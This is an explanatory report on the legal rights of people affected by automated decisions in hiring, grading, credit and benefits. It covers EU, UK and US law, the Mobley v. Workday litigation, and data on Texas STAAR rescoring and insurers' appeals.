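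Whom she should ask can differ between hiring and credit. SCHUFA chose its own methods and sold scores to many lenders, whereas a hiring software supplier often processes applications on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer, not the supplier, owes her an answer.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

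These British safeguards cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". When an organisation assesses whether involvement was meaningful, it has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. An eight-second approval by a recruiter who never opened the résumé would be hard to defend as meaningful. The blind checks by DWP's caseworkers are a much better example of meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

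### Notice

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes Article 22 decisions must tell the people affected that it does so, and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. But an employer that thinks its recruiters make the decisions will also think it doesn't have to give this notice.

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include hiring tools. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. RTR, an Austrian regulator, includes recruitment tools in its explanation of this duty, so a works council could learn of a screening tool before any applicant does. These rules do not apply until December 2027.

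American notice rules vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The statute requires notice to an "employee", so what a rejected applicant receives depends on how the state implements it. Under an older Illinois law, before an employer uses AI to analyse a recorded video interview, it must tell the applicant, explain in general how the AI works and get the applicant's consent.

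From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about employment, education, credit, housing or health care. The rules do not cover public agencies, so they do not protect people claiming public benefits. New York City's audit law also requires notice to job candidates, but investigators found few employers that gave it.

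### An explanation

The leading European case on the right to an explanation began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The customer had the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian courts asked the CJEU what that meant. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, adds that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can tell which of her data it used.

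SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that a company could meet this standard by telling a person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm does not meet it. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must put the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A company can no longer settle the question by invoking secrecy, as SCHUFA tried to do.

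For the software engineer, a useful explanation would be that the system found no evidence of SQL, and that with such evidence she would have scored 72 instead of 61 and passed. She could respond by pointing to the missing column. An employer that uses a language model would have to rerun her application with that evidence added to find out how her score would change. It could not safely copy the reasons the model gave, because those may differ from the principles the system actually applied.

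The rights described so far cover only automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly helps people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out.

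To explain the system's role, an employer would have to say that its agent scored the engineer below the cut score and that a recruiter then confirmed the rejection. The article does not clearly require the employer to disclose that the recruiter took eight seconds to do so.

### When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed them in a regulation of July 8, 2026, part of a package called the digital omnibus. The regulation entered into force less than a week before the August deadline. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the regulation, the delay was caused by late technical standards and by member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities.

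Annex III covers all three kinds of judgment in this report. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists recruitment and selection, as well as the assessment of learning outcomes, which would include grading. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits.

Many systems will be exempt even after December 2027. The act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, so an employer could buy an existing screener in 2029 and still fall outside the rules if the supplier had not significantly changed its design. Replacing the underlying language model can move average scores by tens of points, so there is a good argument that this counts as a significant change, but the regulation does not address it.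 Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The omnibus did not postpone its chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of August 2, 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the December 2027 date for the rules on Annex III systems. Someone who demands an explanation before then can cite the August 2026 date, but an employer has a reasonable argument for refusing.

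### A review by a person

Article 22 and its British replacement let a person obtain human intervention after an automated decision. But if a recruiter was meaningfully involved in approving a rejection, neither law gives the applicant a right to a second review. This is odd when the recruiter mostly followed the machine's recommendation, as reviewers often do.

California's new privacy regulations will let people opt out of automated decisions, with two large exceptions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The second exception covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the technology only to assess a person's ability to perform and the technology works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Many résumé screeners may fit this second exception, which would leave applicants with notice and a right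 to information about the decision.

The California regulations also define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If she doesn't meet all three requirements, the business has in effect automated the decision. This test is more precise than the European one, and an audit trail could provide evidence on each part of it.

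Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, gave people more rights. It required a business that used AI as a substantial factor in an adverse decision to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The state later postponed the act from February 2026 to the end of June, the date HR Dive (2026) still gave in March. The act may have changed again since then, so it is safer to check the current text before relying on these rights.

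The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970 that the Constitution requires notice and a hearing before a state ends someone's welfare payments. The state must still provide that hearing when software flags the case.

### Correcting the data

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision. This right works better for factual errors, such as a wrong date of birth, than for judgments. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the CJEU held that exam answers and an examiner's comments are personal data, but that a candidate can't use this right to change a wrong answer. A candidate could use it if, for instance, someone had mixed up two scripts.

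By that standard, the engineer has a strong claim to have the missing column restored, because the model received incomplete text, but a much weaker claim to have her score changed from 61 to 72. A student who thinks an AI grader undervalued a plainly written essay has a similarly weak claim to a higher mark, since a low mark may be unfair without containing any inaccurate fact.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may give American applicants a right of correction. It covers companies that assemble information about people and supply it to others for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report from such a company, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute errors, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate.

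Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 argue that this law covers Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold used AI to build reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by their "likelihood of success" using personal information from unverified outside sources. If the plaintiffs are right, applicants could see their rankings and dispute the data behind them, even when a recruiter made every decision.

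The result will probably depend on where Eightfold gets its data. The company looks much like a traditional background checker if it gathers outside information about applicants, but more like an ordinary software supplier if it only analyses the résumés employers give it. Eightfold says it uses data that applicants choose to share or its customers provide. The case was still going on in March 2026, so the complaint's claims were still allegations.

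### Compensation

The GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss and other harm, such as distress. The CJEU held in 2023 that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach of the rules, but the damage need not be serious. A rejected applicant will often find it hard to prove financial loss. Even if the missing column kept the engineer off the shortlist, she might not have got the job anyway. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but doesn't give them a separate right to compensation.

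In the United States, people usually seek compensation under discrimination law. They can sue over a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. Illinois's civil rights law now expressly prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a substitute for protected traits. California's employment regulations apply its discrimination law to automated systems, including those that only assist a human decision.

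Federal agencies have withdrawn from this area. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. Private lawsuits therefore matter more now, and the most important so far is *Mobley v. Workday*.

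### *Mobley v. Workday*: is the supplier liable?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a Hewlett Packard job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which suggests his race and approximate age.

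In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software supplier is neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the court reasoned that a company can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. According to the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

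Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She also dismissed a California-law claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination. She allowed the disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed.

The agent theory could make a small bias much easier to detect, because it would let Mobley draw on a supplier's pooled records instead of having to sue each employer separately.

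In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can opt into. At this early stage, Mobley only had to allege a common policy, and he pointed to Workday's use of an AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." After the parties exchange evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for one case.

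Workday next argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, but Judge Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn her ruling later, which would remove the claim that the collective action is based on.

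The ruling of June 22, 2026 dealt with a new version of the complaint, which by then had four named plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the outcome:

| Claim or theory | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under California's employment law | Survived | Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters |
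| Jill Hughes's disability claim | Survived | Her new allegations fell within the changes the court had permitted |
| FaithLinh Rowe's claim of racial bias against Asian American applicants | Dismissed | She had not asked permission to add it |
| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the same procedures in its own hiring | Struck out | The court had not authorised this new theory |

The California ruling extends the state's law to people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. The court also held that a supplier acting as an employer's agent is liable for its own conduct under that law, even if the employer is not.

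Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that screening tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday argued only that she had no permission to add this theory, so the court did not consider whether the theory was right. The two claims that failed also failed for procedural reasons.

Nobody has proved that Workday's tools discriminate. Every ruling so far has concerned which claims may proceed, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. It says that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", that its technology assesses only job qualifications, and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups.

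If customers control the decisions, the argument that they delegated hiring to Workday becomes much weaker. The plaintiffs would need evidence of how often employers departed from the software's recommendations. The statement that the tools ignore protected traits is a less complete answer, because other information can act as a proxy for those traits, as it seems to have done in Amsterdam's welfare model. Published audits of language models can't settle the matter because they tested different systems.

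Workday's own bias tests might have helped settle the dispute, but in June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, Law360 reports. The plaintiffs will probably have to build their own analysis from application records. The ruling also shows that internal testing is a limited safeguard for applicants, since a supplier can cite its tests in public and lawfully withhold the results.

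### Which rights reach an agent that only recommends?

Most organisations say that their agents only recommend. The rules differ greatly in how much weight they give to this:

| Rule | Does it apply when a person approves the agent's recommendation? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the recommendation plays a determining role |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Yes, for high-risk systems that the act covers |
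| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Only if the person's involvement was not meaningful |
| California privacy regulations | Only if the reviewer fails the test for human involvement |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Yes, if the recommendation could change the outcome |
| Illinois and California employment rules | Yes |
| Federal discrimination law | Yes for employers; for suppliers, *Mobley* is testing this |
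| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes, if the agent's output counts as a consumer report |

Human approval does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but the Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that doesn't qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

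Laws that stop applying once a human is involved give organisations an incentive to add a reviewer who changes little. The SCHUFA ruling and California's definition both limit this tactic, but a person would need the organisation's records to show that her reviewer was a formality. Under Article 86, she can demand an explanation without having to prove this first.

The discrimination laws also apply regardless of who made the final decision, but they would probably not help the software engineer. A program that drops columns from résumés at random harms every group equally, so its error is not discrimination unless two-column résumés are more common in a protected group. In most American states, no law on automated decisions gives her a right to have the error corrected.

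## Do appeals correct the errors?

Many schools, employers and agencies will reconsider a decision even where no law on automated decisions requires it. Texas has unusually good data on this. A school district that doubts a pupil's score for a written answer on the state's tests, known as STAAR, can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Districts made 64,489 such requests for the spring 2026 reading tests, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

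### How Texas scores written answers

Texas introduced a scoring engine in December 2023, after redesigned tests gave pupils six to seven times as many written questions. To train the engine, the state gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The contractor retrains the engine during each testing season. In spring 2024, the contractor used answers from that season's random sample, then had the retrained engine score every answer again.

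The engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers that spring. People then scored 28% of them without seeing the engine's score, and the human score became the final one. These were a random tenth of the answers, those with unusual features, and those for which the engine's confidence rating was lowest. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence answers often fall on the border between two scores.

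The scoring rules automatically give a zero to blank pages, refusals, essays in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that copy 80% of their text from the test. In spring 2024, they applied to about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-graders' essays, according to the Texas Education Agency.

### Asking for a second reading

A parent who doubts a score has to ask the district to request a rescore. District staff must include a purchase order number with the request, and the state charges the district $50 only if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. The new reader can raise the score but not lower it.

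Districts made 2,758 requests about reading tests in 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from one another and from the press. That seems to explain the increase, since the scoring is very unlikely to have become 23 times worse in two years. If so, the small number of requests in 2024 was not evidence that the scores were accurate.

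The share of requests that led to a higher score fell from nearly three in ten in 2025 to about one in five in 2026. Requests tripled but raised scores only doubled, so the additional requests succeeded about one time in six. Districts probably sent their strongest cases first.

Rescoring raised scores more often in Dallas than in the state as a whole. The district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and 35% received higher scores, down from 43% the year before, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 students gained points, and seven of them went from failing to passing. Some of the school's students no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

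### Is one in five a high success rate?

Districts chose which tests to send, so we can't conclude that a fifth of all scores were too low. Some districts looked for essays that seemed badly scored. Others picked students close to the next performance level, whether or not the score looked wrong.

A fifth is also less alarming than it sounds, because scorers often disagree and only score increases count in the review. In the random sample from spring 2024, people and the engine gave the same 0-to-6 score for ideas on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level. Their average scores were very close, so the human score was probably higher in about half of the disagreements. If a district had sent in machine-scored essays at random, new readers would have raised the ideas score on roughly 20% to 25% of them. The actual requests also include short answers, on which scorers agree more often,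 so the rate for a random mix of essays and short answers would be lower.

In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not necessarily which score was right.

That is a reasonable explanation for an overall rate of one in five, but it doesn't explain the third-grade results. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. In the 2024 random sample, people and the engine had differed by two points or more on ideas in only 7% of third-grade essays. Dallas may have been good at finding the worst cases, but ordinary disagreement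 would not produce many four-point gains. I would check the automatic zeros first, though this is only a guess. They were most common in third grade in 2024, and an essay that wrongly received one could easily gain four points.

### Why "less than 0.5%" is not an error rate

The state prefers a different figure. Less than 0.5% of written answers on reading tests had their scores changed in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). But about 3.2 million students took those tests, and districts requested rescoring for at most about 2% of them. The state's figure counts all the other answers as unchanged, although nobody reread most of them after the results came out. By the same measure, less than 0.1% of scores changed in 2024, because districts made so few requests.

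The random sample is a better guide than either percentage, because neither the districts nor the engine selected the essays in it. In spring 2024, human scorers and the engine differed by at least two points on ideas in 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade. Some of those differences were the human scorers' mistakes. But the sample may slightly understate the engine's errors, because the contractor had retrained it on some of the same essays.

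### People first scored 42% of the corrected answers

People made scoring errors too. They had given 42% of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and the engine had given the other 58%. People score only about a quarter of all answers, so an answer scored by a person was about twice as likely to have its score raised as one scored by the engine.

This doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people, because people score many of the hardest answers. On low-confidence essays in 2024, two human readers gave the same score 12 percentage points less often than on the random sample. Districts may also have asked about human scores more often than machine scores. To compare the two fairly, the state would have to publish how many requests of each kind failed.

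However, the 42% weakens the case for Texas going back to human scoring alone, because students would still receive some wrong scores and need a way to challenge them.

### The state's defence on cost and speed

Jake Kobersky, a spokesman for the state agency, told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The agency also told The Austin Chronicle that the switch had saved about $9.8 million net from 2023 to 2024. The agency says it pauses scoring if an engine stops matching human scores closely enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all the affected answers.

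These are good reasons to let an engine give the first score, but they don't justify the fee. The engine alone scored about 7 million reading and writing answers in spring 2024, so the state's estimate comes to less than $3 for each additional answer people would have to score. An individual request involves more administration, but probably not enough to bring the cost to $50. The fee presumably also discourages hopeless requests. If the state charged for all roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026, districts paid about $2.6 million.

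Texas now automatically has essays rescored for students within one point of the next performance level, so these students no longer need a request. House Bill 8 requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency started early. Districts receive a report with the old and new scores (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

Automatic rescoring provides a human reading for the students to whom a single point matters most, and their families don't have to know about the process or pay for it. But it works only if the original total is nearly right. If a student is three points short of passing because her essay was scored four points too low, the essay isn't automatically rescored. The process also covers only essays, so correcting a mistake on a short answer still requires a request.

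### Effects on school ratings

Texas school districts have their own reasons to appeal. The state grades schools from A to F, largely on these tests, and five consecutive failing grades for one school can lead to a state takeover of the whole district.

Arlington, a large school district near Dallas, had people rescore about 4,300 tests from 2025 at a cost of more than $170,000. Six schools rose by a letter grade, including one that went from an F to a D, and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The district's own rating rose only from 76 to 77. If the whole cost came from $50 fees for unsuccessful requests, about 900 requests succeeded, or roughly a fifth.

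The state's education commissioner acknowledged that the agency had processed some scores incorrectly. Arlington said it had submitted its requests on time, but the first ratings left out the results, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The district had to appeal again in September and received the higher ratings in December.

Rescoring can make the ratings less comparable even as it corrects individual scores. Suppose two schools have the same essays and scoring errors, but only one is in a district that pays for rescoring. That school's rating can only rise, while the other's stays the same. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, also complains that the rating system treats scores as exact even though the state says writing scores vary. About 37% of the 79 tests she sent for rescoring in 2025 came back with higher scores.

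### Appeals against insurers' denials of care

American health insurers provide a comparison. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance programme mainly for older people, often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. In 2024 the plans denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The figures include denials by people as well as any that involved software.

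Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate for the rest would probably have been lower than 80.7%. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, that would be about 900,000, more than twice the number that were reversed.

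The share of wrong decisions that an appeal system corrects is:

share corrected = share of wrong decisions that people appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If people appealed only 11.5% of wrong denials, even perfect reviewers would leave the other 88.5% in place. Getting more people to appeal would correct many more errors than improving the reviewers.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that appeals were again rare in 2025 and that 67% of those in Medicare Advantage succeeded. The success rate was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be real, because the newer figures come from a different set of disclosures, which LeadingAge says covered 14 companies.

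Appeals against insurers succeed much more often than appeals against Texas's essay scores, but this doesn't prove that insurers make worse decisions. A doctor can add a missing test result or explain why the patient meets the insurer's criteria, whereas a Texas reader sees only the same essay. Some of the original denials may therefore have been reasonable given the information the insurer had. Allowing new evidence on appeal can still correct the outcome for the patient, and rejected job applicants would also benefit from being able to submit it.

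### What makes an appeal work

People need to know that they can appeal. Texas had published its rescoring procedure by December 2023, but few districts used it until they heard about it from others. A short notice with each score could tell families directly how to ask for another reading and whether a person or the engine had scored the essay, which the state evidently records.

People also need enough of the record to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. A parent who has the essay, the scoring rubric and the points for each part can ask a teacher whether the score looks right. Texas helps by publishing rubrics and scored examples for its released tests.

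A fee discourages the people who can least afford to lose it. At the 2026 success rate, a parent paying the $50 fee would have had about a four in five chance of losing it. Ben Jones, principal of the Dallas high school where seven students' results changed to a pass, doubts that parents there would take the risk, since most of the students come from low-income families. The district paid instead, but a student's chance of a correction shouldn't depend on the district's budget. If the state worries about too many requests, it could give each family one free request a year.

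The new reader should not know the first score, because a machine's recommendation easily influences reviewers. Ideally she would also not know that the essay was under appeal, since that might make her more generous. The state could mix appealed essays in with others that need a score. I would keep the rule against lowering scores, because without it families would risk a lower score by appealing.

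The answer to an appeal also has to come in time to be useful. Some students in Texas spent weeks of the summer thinking they had failed. An employer that takes three months to admit it misread an application will usually have filled the job, and a patient may not be able to wait for treatment.

An organisation that finds one error should look for others like it. Texas did this in 2026 with another type of question, in which students type a word, a number or a short phrase. Experts looked for answers that deserved credit but did not fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". About 27,200 students gained points, more than twice the number of scores that the state raised on request. Nine schools and five districts received higher ratings, and no district had to appeal (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*). The scoring engine had not scored any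 of these answers, but the same kind of search would work on those it does score.

Massachusetts likewise had all the essays affected by its technical fault rescored, not only those that someone had questioned. Texas could have started a similar search in 2025, when about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted for rescoring received higher scores. If 5% of third-grade essays had serious scoring errors, rereading 1,000 chosen at random would have estimated that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would also have included children whose districts had never asked for a second reading.
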